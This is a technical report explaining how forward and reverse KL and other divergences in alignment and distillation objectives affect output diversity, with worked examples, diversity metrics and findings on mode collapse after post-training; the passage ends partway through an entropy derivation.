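# Matching the divergence in alignment objectives to how many acceptable answers a task has

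## The proposed rule and the terms it uses

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant in later training stages, by rewarding good answers or having it imitate a stronger model. The objective in these later stages usually contains a divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Some divergences let the model concentrate its probability on a few answers, while others push it to spread probability across many. A common rule of thumb is to choose between them according to how many acceptable answers the task has.

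The prompt "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, and a model should give it every time. "Tell me a riddle" has thousands of acceptable answers, so a model that always tells the same riddle is a poor source of riddles, even if that riddle is good. Both prompts come from *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), which sorts requests by the kind of variation a user would find meaningful. The same model has to handle both prompts, and often a single training objective has shaped its answers to both. The proposed rule starts from the question of whether one objective can suit both.

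### Policies, rewards and targets

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so for each prompt the model defines a distribution over every answer it could write. This distribution is called the policy. The reference model is the model before the current stage of training. A reward is a number attached to an answer, with higher numbers for better answers. The target distribution is the one the policy would reach if training solved its objective perfectly. Every objective of this sort implies a target distribution, though developers often don't write it down.

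Preference training starts from human judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these judgments and then train the policy to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(policy‖reference).

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model and is scaled by β. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) gives the implied target, in which the probability of an answer y is proportional to reference(y) · exp(reward(y)/β). Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), has the same ideal solution but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It expresses the reward through the ratio of policy to reference probability and fits the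 human comparisons with a simple classification loss.

Training on verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as unit tests or a proof checker, that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that the ideal target is the original model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its right answers unchanged. If the original model produces one valid proof 6% of the time, another 2% of the time and invalid proofs otherwise, the target model produces the two valid proofs 75% and 25% of the time.

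In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, usually a larger one, so the teacher's distribution is the target. Older methods train the student on a fixed set of texts, which differ from what the student will write after training. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by having the student write the text and the teacher supply next-token probabilities at each position (*On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023).

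### Two directions of one divergence

The usual divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. For distributions P and Q over the same answers,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The sum weights each answer by its probability under P, so swapping P and Q changes the result. Forward KL is KL(target‖policy) and reverse KL is KL(policy‖target). Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, so that the target is (0.5, 0.5), while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms:

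- forward KL = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51
- reverse KL = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The gap widens as the policy gives the second answer less probability. At (0.99, 0.01), forward KL is about 1.61 and reverse KL about 0.64. If the policy drops the second answer, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL rises only to log 2, about 0.69. If the policy instead gives 0.45 to each good answer and 0.10 to a bad one that the target excludes, forward KL is only about 0.11, while reverse KL is infinite.

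Forward KL is called mass-covering because it penalizes a policy for missing anything the target contains. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking (a mode is a peak of a distribution) because it penalizes a policy for straying outside the target but penalizes it relatively little for ignoring some of the peaks. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that other literature calls the two inclusive and exclusive. They are also called zero-avoiding and zero-forcing.

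Forward and reverse KL are both f-divergences. An f-divergence averages f(t) over the target, where t = policy(y)/target(y) is the ratio for each answer and f, called the generator, is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the policy gives probability to an answer that has none under the target, the definition adds a separate term, which is zero for forward KL and infinite for reverse KL. The generator determines how heavily the divergence penalizes too much probability compared with too little. The values below are for the same example, with the policy at (0.9, 0.1).

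| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | 0.51 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2 + 2t − 4√t | 0.42 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | 0.37 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ t log(2t/(t+1)) + ½ log(2/(t+1)) | 0.10 |

As α changes, the alpha-divergences vary continuously between the two KL directions. In Kruszewski and colleagues' numbering, α near 0 is forward KL and α near 1 is reverse KL. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the opposite numbering, so this report converts its values. Jensen-Shannon compares both the policy and the target with an even mixture of the two, so it can never exceed log 2, even for distributions with no overlap. Its value of 0.10 therefore does not mean that the policy is closer to the target than the other rows suggest.

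Writers use "forward" and "reverse" both for divergences that measure how far the policy is from the target and for penalties that tie the policy to the reference model. Here a forward penalty is KL(reference‖policy), and a reverse penalty, the standard one in RLHF, is KL(policy‖reference). This convention is not universal, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) calls KL(policy‖reference) the forward divergence. A claim that "forward KL preserves diversity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two distributions are compared and in what order.

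### Measuring spread and coverage

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: H = −Σ policy(y) · log policy(y). Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of answers. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of log 4, about 1.39, and an effective number of exactly 4. If the policy gives one of the four 97% and the others 1% each, the effective number falls to about 1.2, although all four remain possible. Neither quantity depends on whether the answers are good, so even a model that writes random characters has very high entropy.

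For tasks with an automatic check, researchers more often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers to a problem, with n at least k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. They then average over problems. With 10 samples of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, about 0.78. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased.

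Pass@1 measures precision, and pass@k for a large k measures coverage. The best code model in that study solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample each, and produced at least one working program for 77.5% of them within 100 samples. The best temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities as it writes, also depends on the measure. For one mid-sized model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when one success among many tries is enough but hurts when the first try has to be right. Pass@k gives no credit for a second, different solution, so it measures coverage of problems rather than variety among the answers to any one of them.

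### The rule and its three assumptions

With these terms the rule comes down to two claims:

1. When a task has few acceptable answers, train with a mode-seeking divergence such as reverse KL.
2. When a task has many, train with a mass-covering divergence such as forward KL, or with something between the two.

Concentrating probability on one answer does no harm when only that answer is right, since probability placed elsewhere is mostly wasted, but it loses most of the acceptable answers when there are thousands. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report the claim about tasks with many answers as a common belief, though they dispute how well it carries over to reinforcement learning.

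Some experiments support the rule. When Agarwal and colleagues distilled models that summarise news articles, the students' summaries became less varied as the divergence moved from forward KL through Jensen-Shannon to reverse KL. The more mode-seeking divergences often gave better summaries, especially at high temperature, and lowering the temperature shrank the differences. Across all their tasks, they concluded that the "optimal divergence seems to be task-dependent". For mathematics, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two KL directions as penalties while training a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The reverse penalty did better, and the suggested reason is that a forward penalty "keeps entropy higher than is useful for math reasoning". This closely matches the rule's first claim, but the evidence comes from one small model, and the penalty measured divergence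 from the reference model rather than from a target of correct answers.

The rule makes three assumptions that are open to challenge: that someone can count the acceptable answers, that the divergence determines coverage, and that open-ended tasks need coverage.

Acceptable answers are harder to count than the opening prompts suggest. Even the question about the largest Spanish-speaking country has two defensible answers, Mexico by population and Argentina by area. A mathematics problem may have one correct result and a dozen ways of reaching it, and two riddles may differ only in wording, so the number depends on what counts as a different answer. That number may also be the wrong basis for choosing a divergence. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a distillation method built around debate between models, chooses the divergence by task and uses reverse KL for code. Its formal argument starts from a prompt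 with several distinct correct programs, which by count alone should favour a covering divergence. It uses reverse KL because the student has to commit to one implementation and finish it coherently, since half of one program joined to half of another seldom runs. For agent tasks, where several sequences of actions would do, the method uses Jensen-Shannon instead. Its criterion is whether an answer can safely mix alternatives, rather than how many alternatives exist.

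There is a mathematical reason to doubt that the choice of divergence decides coverage. Forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon all reach zero when the policy equals the target, so, as Go and colleagues point out, a policy able to represent the target exactly has the same optimum under any of them. The choice matters when the policy cannot represent the target, or when one divergence makes a good solution easier to find in training. If the target puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a policy that matches it will nearly always give that answer. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how differences in reward compare with differences in reference probability. Calling reverse KL "mode-seeking" can also mislead when it is used as a penalty. *Adversarial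 Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the reverse KL penalty into two parts, one of which is an entropy bonus. A stronger penalty therefore encourages the policy to spread its probability over more answers, as long as those answers are already likely under the reference model.

The most direct opposition to the assumption that open-ended tasks call for covering comes from *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which recommends forward KL for classification, where there are few possible outputs and few modes, and reverse KL for open-ended text. They argue that a small student cannot represent everything a large teacher might write. If forced to cover it all, the student gives probability to text the teacher would almost never produce, and much of that text is bad. Their students trained with reverse KL beat the standard methods on five instruction-following test sets, and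 the paper reports a negligible loss of diversity.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success on an open-ended task. Someone who requests a riddle once needs only one good riddle, so a model that can produce just fifty is enough. Someone who asks every day, or a million people who ask the same model, will notice the limit. Gu and colleagues worry mainly about the quality of each answer, while the rule's second claim is about the whole collection of answers. A divergence can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

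## Counting acceptable answers and measuring lost diversity

The number 196 has nine divisors. We can find this by listing them, or by writing 196 as 2² × 7² and noting that each prime can appear in a divisor zero, one or two times, which gives 3 × 3 combinations. So the question "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one acceptable answer if we count results, at least two if we count methods, and millions if we count every wording of every correct explanation. The policy gives each wording its own probability, but the person who asked would see them all as one answer, or perhaps two.

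Applying the rule first requires deciding which differences between answers count. The usual standard is functional diversity, the number of answers that differ in a way a user would care about. Jain and colleagues at Meta and MIT (revised April 2026) treat two answers as equivalent if someone who has read one would find the other redundant. They distinguish eight kinds of request, and what makes an answer redundant depends on the kind.

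| Kind of request | Example | What may usefully vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Only the wording |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary six-sided die. | The option picked |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Practical or design problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy. | The solution or the method |
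| Encyclopedic question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Tone, genre, theme, structure and the like |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The viewpoint |

Tasks in the top four rows can have many acceptable answers, even though a program can check them. For example, there are about twenty Spanish-speaking countries, and any of them would pass. A random choice needs the right probabilities as well as coverage, since a die that lands on four nine times out of ten can still show all six faces but isn't fair. For encyclopedic questions, the emphasis can vary but the facts should not. Two good answers about Newton may stress different achievements, but a model that varies the facts to seem less repetitive is making things up.

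Whether mathematics is a task with "few acceptable answers" depends on whether anyone wants more than one solution method. A model that gives three different divisor counts for 196 is unreliable, but one that reaches the correct count, nine, by three different methods would make a good tutor. Counting distinct final answers gives the second model a score of one, the same as a model that produces a single solution every time.

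Some requests look more open than they are. A request to rephrase "The government should do more" allows many wordings but only one meaning. Another prompt in the collection comes from a parent who wants a name for a son and gets anxious when offered several options. Each reply should contain one name, but the model could reasonably suggest different names to different parents, so the relevant variety is across replies rather than within one.

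Even once the kind of request is settled, the number of acceptable answers depends on how finely one divides them. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, treat two metaphors about time as the same idea if both compare time to a river, whatever comes after. Under Jain and colleagues' definition, a gloomy river metaphor and a comic one could count as two answers, since tone is one of the elements that may vary. Both choices are valid, but they would give the same model different scores.

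### Four ways to measure difference

The simplest measure compares words. Vocabulary diversity is

1 − (distinct words found in both answers) / (distinct words found in either).

A diversity score based on shared words can be higher for two wordings of the same answer than for two different answers. If a user asks for a number between 1 and 100, "I picked the number 42" and "I picked the number 87" are different answers, but they share four of six distinct words, which gives a diversity of 0.33. If the user asks for a riddle, "What gets wetter the more it dries? A towel" and "You dry yourself and I end up soaked. Who am I? A towel" are the same riddle reworded, yet they share only two of nineteen distinct words, so their diversity is 0.89.

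Embedding diversity is meant to measure differences in meaning. A language model turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The diversity of a pair is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This should handle the towel better, but it can miss differences of opinion. Two essays on whether cities should favour cars share most of their subject matter even if they reach opposite conclusions, so their vectors may point in similar directions.

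A third approach sorts answers into functional classes and counts the classes. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of 100 prompts that each allow many good answers, includes a classifier that predicts whether a user who has seen one answer would benefit from seeing another. The classifier applies one notion of difference to every prompt. Jain and colleagues instead give a language model a definition of difference for each type of request and have it judge each pair of answers. They link the pairs judged equivalent and count the separate clusters. This can undercount the classes, because if the model judges A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, all three end up in one cluster even if it judged A and C different.

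The entropy H can then measure how evenly the answers fall across the classes. Five riddles that fall into classes of three, one and one count as three answers, but their effective number, exp(H), is about 2.6. Researchers call H semantic entropy when the classes stand for meanings rather than exact strings. The Vendi score gives a similar effective number from embeddings, without sorting the answers into classes.

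The measures also give conflicting results on real model outputs. Jain and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash questions with a single correct answer, five times each. When they followed each reply with a request for a different response, vocabulary diversity was 0.76, twice the 0.38 from ordinary sampling. But ordinary sampling produced 2.55 distinct answers on average, and the repeated requests produced only 1.30. The word-based measure therefore rated the more consistent method as more diverse, on questions where a second answer is nearly always an error.

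To find out which measure best matches human perception, they recruited 22 annotators to label the same 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as "same" or "different". Half judged only whether a user would see a meaningful difference, and the other half also received the definition for that kind of request. The majority votes of the two groups correlated at 0.90, so the definitions seem to describe distinctions that people already make. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the votes of the unguided group. This correlation measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 when they agree perfectly.

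| Measure | All pairs | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary diversity | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Compression (how poorly the pair compresses) | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Guided judge, GPT-4o | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
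| Guided judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Guided judge, Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The guided judges do best overall, mostly because they do well on the easy cases. Each perfect score is based on only 15 pairs. In creative writing, plain embedding distance did better than two of the three judges, and the annotators agreed least, 74% of the time. The study has no results for mathematics because several annotators did not know enough of it to follow the solutions, so the researchers dropped those pairs. Mathematics is the one kind of task where different methods can lead to the same result, and there is no human evidence that a judge can tell two such methods from one method reworded.

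### Asking for the right kind of variety

The same definitions can guide sampling. In Jain and colleagues' method, the model first classifies the request and then gets an instruction that names the variation wanted. For a mathematics problem, it must keep the answer and change the strategy, while for a story it must change elements such as tone, genre or point of view. The model can write several answers in one go or one at a time with the earlier ones in view.

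Claude 4 Sonnet gave 1.47 distinct answers out of five to each creative prompt under ordinary sampling at temperature 1. A generic request for a different response raised this to 2.98, and the request that named the creative elements raised it to 4.62. In mathematics, the corresponding counts of distinct strategies were 1.04, 1.38 and 2.49. When GPT-4o wrote one solution at a time, its count in mathematics rose only from 1.27 to 1.31. The method also depends on the model recognising the kind of request. The three commercial models did so 82% to 86% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 56% and Mistral 7B 46%.

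On questions with one correct answer, the aim is instead to reduce the number of distinct answers, and GPT-4o's fell from an average of 2.11 in five responses to exactly 1. This shows consistency but not accuracy, because five copies of the same wrong answer also count as one answer. On the hard trivia questions that make up most of this group, its accuracy was 36% under ordinary sampling and 28% with the new instruction, a gap small enough to be noise.

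Jain and colleagues argue that part of the trade-off many papers report between diversity and quality comes from the metrics used. A reward model gave a riddle whose answer is a map a score of 0.92 and a riddle whose answer is footsteps 0.07, while a judge using a checklist written for the prompt rated both "very good". By the reward model's scores, a system that sometimes tells the footsteps riddle looks worse than one that always tells the map riddle. GPT-4o showed a large trade-off when the researchers plotted vocabulary diversity against reward, but it nearly disappeared when they used functional diversity and checklist scores.

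*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness using far more human data, with 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. Reward models and language-model judges tracked the average rating noticeably less well among answers that people considered similarly good. A policy that maximises such a reward will favour some acceptable answers over others for reasons that most people would not share.

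Some of the trade-off remains, though. Checklist scores run from 1 to 5, and when GPT-4o wrote all five answers in one reply, its score fell from 4.66 to 3.66 on practical problems and from 4.41 to 3.39 on encyclopedic questions. In creative writing it fell only from 4.78 to 4.45. Writing the answers one at a time cut the losses by roughly half or more, which suggests that some of the drop came from fitting five answers into a reply limited to 1,024 tokens. Some problems, such as how to tighten a doorknob, may also have fewer than five good solutions.

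### How much variety training removes

Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among repeated answers to one prompt and among answers to different prompts. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared models with people in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. In one task, people had twice chosen a colour for each of 199 words. A person's two choices for a word tended to be closer together than two different people's choices, as one would expect if individuals associate the same word with different colours. The researchers then simulated 150 people with each model, using invented biographies or higher temperatures. They tested five pairs of models of about 7 billion parameters, each consisting of one model with preference training and one without. No model reached human diversity, and the preference-trained model was usually the less diverse of the pair.

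The largest measurement so far uses Infinity-Chat, the dataset behind the "Artificial Hivemind" study. Jiang and colleagues filtered real conversations with GPT-4 and found 26,070 requests that allow many good answers, 58% of which ask for creative content. They took 100 of these prompts and sampled 50 answers to each from each of more than 70 models, reporting 25 models in detail. For each model and prompt, they averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and still in 61% when they used a sampling method designed to increase variety, with the temperature at 2.

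Answers from different models were almost as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if each had its own style.

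A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret on its own. Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers from the whole pool score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs come from different prompts, and two metaphors about time would score higher even if they shared only that subject. The missing baseline is the similarity among 50 people's answers to the same prompt. But counts of functionally distinct answers also support the finding. Jain and colleagues ran all but two of the same prompts and found that five answers contained, on average, 1.75 distinct ones for GPT-4o, 1.70 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

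Neither study shows what the models were like before alignment. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) compares base models with their aligned versions, including Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token and gives the effective number of plausible next tokens. Alignment typically cut it by a factor of two to five, and by up to ten at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 2 allows about a thousand equally likely continuations, while 1.2 allows about six. However, the branching factor counts wordings, so a model with ten ways to phrase one riddle would look more varied than a model with a single phrasing for each of five riddles.

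Labelling the content of outputs gets around this problem. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), each model writes stories that begin "Once upon a time", and a labelling step records features such as the setting. The entropy of the labels measures variety in content. It fell substantially from base to instruction-tuned models under every prompting method. Among the tuned models, the larger ones were mostly less diverse, so scale has not been fixing the loss of diversity.

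Olmo 3's developers released the model from every stage of training, so researchers can measure diversity after each one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each, on 15 tasks. Two of the training paths use the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Embedding diversity changed as follows, in percentage points of the base model's level.

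| Training path | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (learns to reason step by step) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The same methods removed diversity at different points, and the obvious difference is the data. The Think model learned from the writing of only two teacher models, while the Instruct model learned from a broader mixture. A third path applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model and kept 93% of its diversity, which is hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning itself causes diversity collapse. The choice of divergence doesn't explain the results well either, because diversity fell most during imitation of example answers, a stage whose standard loss is mass-covering.

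Creative writing in this study is the clearest real case of diversity metrics disagreeing. From the base model to the final Think model, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories became more varied in wording but more similar in content. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

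A base model that gives sixteen different wrong answers is very diverse, but training ought to remove that kind of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so the model had narrowed its range of good answers. On a set of basic Python problems, only 38% remained, so most of the apparent collapse came from the disappearance of broken programs.

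Jain and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already aligned, another 1,000 steps of preference training. This had mixed effects on the number of functionally distinct answers, although they concluded that functional diversity "does not collapse and sometimes increases". On one set of prompts, online DPO raised the number of distinct creative answers out of five from 2.51 to 3.31, while GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered it to 1.67. GRPO also lowered the number for practical problems from 2.68 to 1.16, but raised it for questions with one correct answer from 1.45 to 4.00. Both of these changes are undesirable, and an average over all tasks would largely hide them because they go in opposite directions.

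### Why sampled counts come out too low

The natural way to estimate how many acceptable answers a prompt has is to sample from a model and count the distinct answers. If the model has collapsed, the estimate will be too low. Suppose a prompt has 20 equally good answers, and a model gives one of them 90.5% of the time and each of the others 0.5%. Five samples will contain about 1.5 distinct answers on average, and fifty will contain about 5. The effective number of answers, computed from the model's exact probabilities, is 1.8. Fifty samples from a model that gave all 20 answers equally often would contain about 18 of them.

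Someone applying the rule to that first estimate would conclude that the prompt has few acceptable answers and choose a mode-seeking divergence. If that narrowed the model further, the next count would seem to confirm the choice. Entropy estimates can also be too low, even when the model has not lost diversity. Yang warns that averaging the log-probabilities of a limited number of sampled tokens misses the long tail of the distribution and so underestimates its entropy.

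Pooling several models adds only limited diversity because their answers tend to overlap. On the Infinity-Chat prompts, the combined answers of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only about 1.6 to 2.1 on Jain and colleagues' functional count, depending on the kind of request.

Going back to the base model is better, but base models also favour some answers over others. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they planned to test. The model still favoured a particular image for four of the five test topics. When they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still called time a river in 48% of its answers. It adopted the sandwich comparison only when they included five to seven copies of the example. By contrast, a single example of an image the model already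 favoured raised that image's share to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining. They also produced similar convergence in base models through prompting alone.

Asking for variation directly and checking each new answer for quality is safer, because errors that inflate the count are as bad as collapse that lowers it. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 1.47 to 4.62 distinct creative answers with the same weights and the same prompts, so the model could already produce the other answers. The 4.62 figure is a lower bound because the researchers drew only five answers.

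## What mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences do

If a policy can represent the target exactly, the target is its optimum under both forward and reverse KL. *SelecTKD* (2025), which presents a distillation method, proves that when a student can set every probability freely, the target is the only point where training can settle under either direction. The direction can therefore change the result only if the policy cannot represent the target or training stops before the policy reaches it.

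### When the policy cannot match the target

German has two common two-word ways to say "Thank you": "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank". *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) uses them to show what goes wrong when a translation model picks all its words at once and independently. If such a model can write both phrases, it can also write "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön", which are both incorrect.

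To put numbers on this, place "Danke schön" on the left, "Vielen Dank" on the right and the two bad blends together in the middle. The target gives left 0.48, middle 0.04 and right 0.48. The policy takes each word from the right-hand phrase with probability t and from the left-hand phrase with probability 1 − t, so the only distributions it can produce have the form

((1−t)², 2t(1−t), t²).

No value of t gives the target. The table shows the best the policy can do under each divergence.

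| | Left | Middle (bad) | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest forward KL, t = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Lowest reverse KL, t ≈ 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 2.08 | 0.64 |

Forward KL weights each gap by the target's probability. The two good phrases carry 96% of that weight, and moving t away from 0.5 makes one of them rarer, so forward KL is lowest at t = 0.5. Half the policy's output is then ungrammatical, but this adds little to the divergence because the blends carry only 4% of the weight. Reverse KL weights each gap by the policy's own probability. At t = 0.5 the blends carry half of that weight, and the policy makes them 12.5 times as likely as the target does. Reverse KL is lowest near t = 0.06 or, by symmetry, near 0.94, where the policy produces one good phrase 89% of the time and almost never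 produces the other. A policy with three free probabilities would match the target under either divergence.

GX-Chen and colleagues show the same contrast with curves. They fit a Gaussian, a bell curve with only a centre and a width to adjust, to a target with more than one peak. The Gaussian fits one peak under reverse KL and spreads across the peaks under forward KL. When they instead fit a policy that has a separate probability for each option, both reverse and forward KL recover the whole target. The usual pictures of mode-seeking and mass-covering come from the Gaussian case, but they count language models among the flexible families, like the policy in the second case.

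*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, derives the exact reverse KL for a policy confined to one of several separate groups of answers. If the policy reproduces one group perfectly and gives the others no probability, reverse KL equals −log of that group's share of the target, so it is lowest when the policy covers the largest group. If that share is one half, reverse KL is again log 2, whether the other half of the target is one answer or a thousand.

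On the thank-you prompt, the mass-covering forward-KL policy is wrong half the time and the mode-seeking policy 11% of the time, although the mode-seeking policy produces "Vielen Dank" only about three times in a thousand answers. The prompt has two acceptable answers, so a rule based on counting them would lean towards the policy that makes more mistakes. A mode-seeking divergence can be the better choice when a task has several acceptable answers but the answers in between are bad, which is also the reasoning behind MAD-OPD's use of reverse KL for code. If the answers in between were good, as they might be for two lists of gift ideas that can be mixed freely, the forward-KL policy would make no mistakes.

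### How restricted language models are

Most language models avoid this problem because they generate words in order. After "Danke" they can give nearly all their probability to "schön", and after "Vielen" to "Dank", so they can represent both phrases without the blends. Models that fill in several positions at once can't always do this. *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how masked diffusion models, which start from blanked-out text and predict many words in parallel, still combine parts of valid sentences into invalid ones.

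Ordinary models have a restriction of their own in the last layer. The model summarises the text so far as a vector, called an embedding, and compares it with a fixed vector for each word to get a score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) points to the words king, queen, man and woman, whose vectors form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, the logits of king and woman always add up to the same total as those of queen and man, so

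p(king) · p(woman) = p(queen) · p(man).

The model then can't correctly predict the next word in a sentence where only "king" and "woman" make sense and both are equally likely. Like the translator, it must either include a wrong word or drop a right one.

A more general limit is capacity. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analyse a simplified last layer and find that storing a next-token distribution with k equally likely options takes about k times as much capacity as storing one with a single option, and that the embedding has to grow in proportion to k. When they trained small transformers on synthetic text with known probabilities, predictions were worse where more continuations were possible, and the models erred by giving probability to words that could not follow. The pattern was less clean in OLMo 2, but at similar estimated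 frequency in the training data, the 1B and 13B models differed more in contexts with more plausible continuations. Structure in real language weakens the effect because a model can learn a rule once and apply it to many contexts.

This supports Gu and colleagues' premise in *MiniLLM* that a small student cannot cover everything a large teacher might write. It also means that students are most likely to fall short of their teachers on open-ended text, so the choice of divergence can matter most there.

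### When training has not reached the target yet

Even a policy that can match the target takes time to get there, and the two directions correct a missing answer at very different speeds. For one token, the gradient with respect to its logit is

- forward KL: student − teacher
- reverse KL: student · (log(student/teacher) − KL(student‖teacher)),

where "student" and "teacher" stand for the probabilities that each gives the token. Training moves the logit in the opposite direction to the gradient. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.999 and 0.001. For the neglected token the forward gradient is −0.499 and the reverse gradient is about −0.007, some 70 times smaller. The factor "student" in front of the bracket is the reason: the rarer the token, the weaker the correction. With enough steps the student recovers the token anyway, but a short run may end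 first.

*Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compares an untrained student with its teacher at every position of 320 responses and sorts the positions by how much the two disagree. In the tenth with the most disagreement, the student's average shortfall on tokens that the teacher rated more highly was 0.406 in probability, compared with 0.014 in the eighth tenth, so the options the student is missing are concentrated at a small share of positions.

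Once the student is close to the teacher, the choice between forward and reverse KL stops mattering. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that the two gradients agree to first order near the optimum, as do those of smooth f-divergences in general, up to a constant factor. This requires the ratio of student to teacher probability to be near 1 for every token. A tiny average KL doesn't guarantee that, because the student can still give a rare token a hundredth of the probability it should have. For an open-ended prompt with many individually unlikely answers, forward and reverse KL can therefore give different gradients long after the loss looks small.

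### What happens to entropy

Zucchet and Linderman also work out how each direction affects the spread of a student's distribution when the student cannot match its teacher. Their theory uses a toy student, a single softmax layer that receives a random vector for each context and has to reproduce a different next-token distribution for each. With too many contexts, the layer cannot reproduce all the distributions.

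Under forward KL, the fully trained student satisfies, on average over contexts,

H(student) = H(teacher) + KL(teacher‖student).

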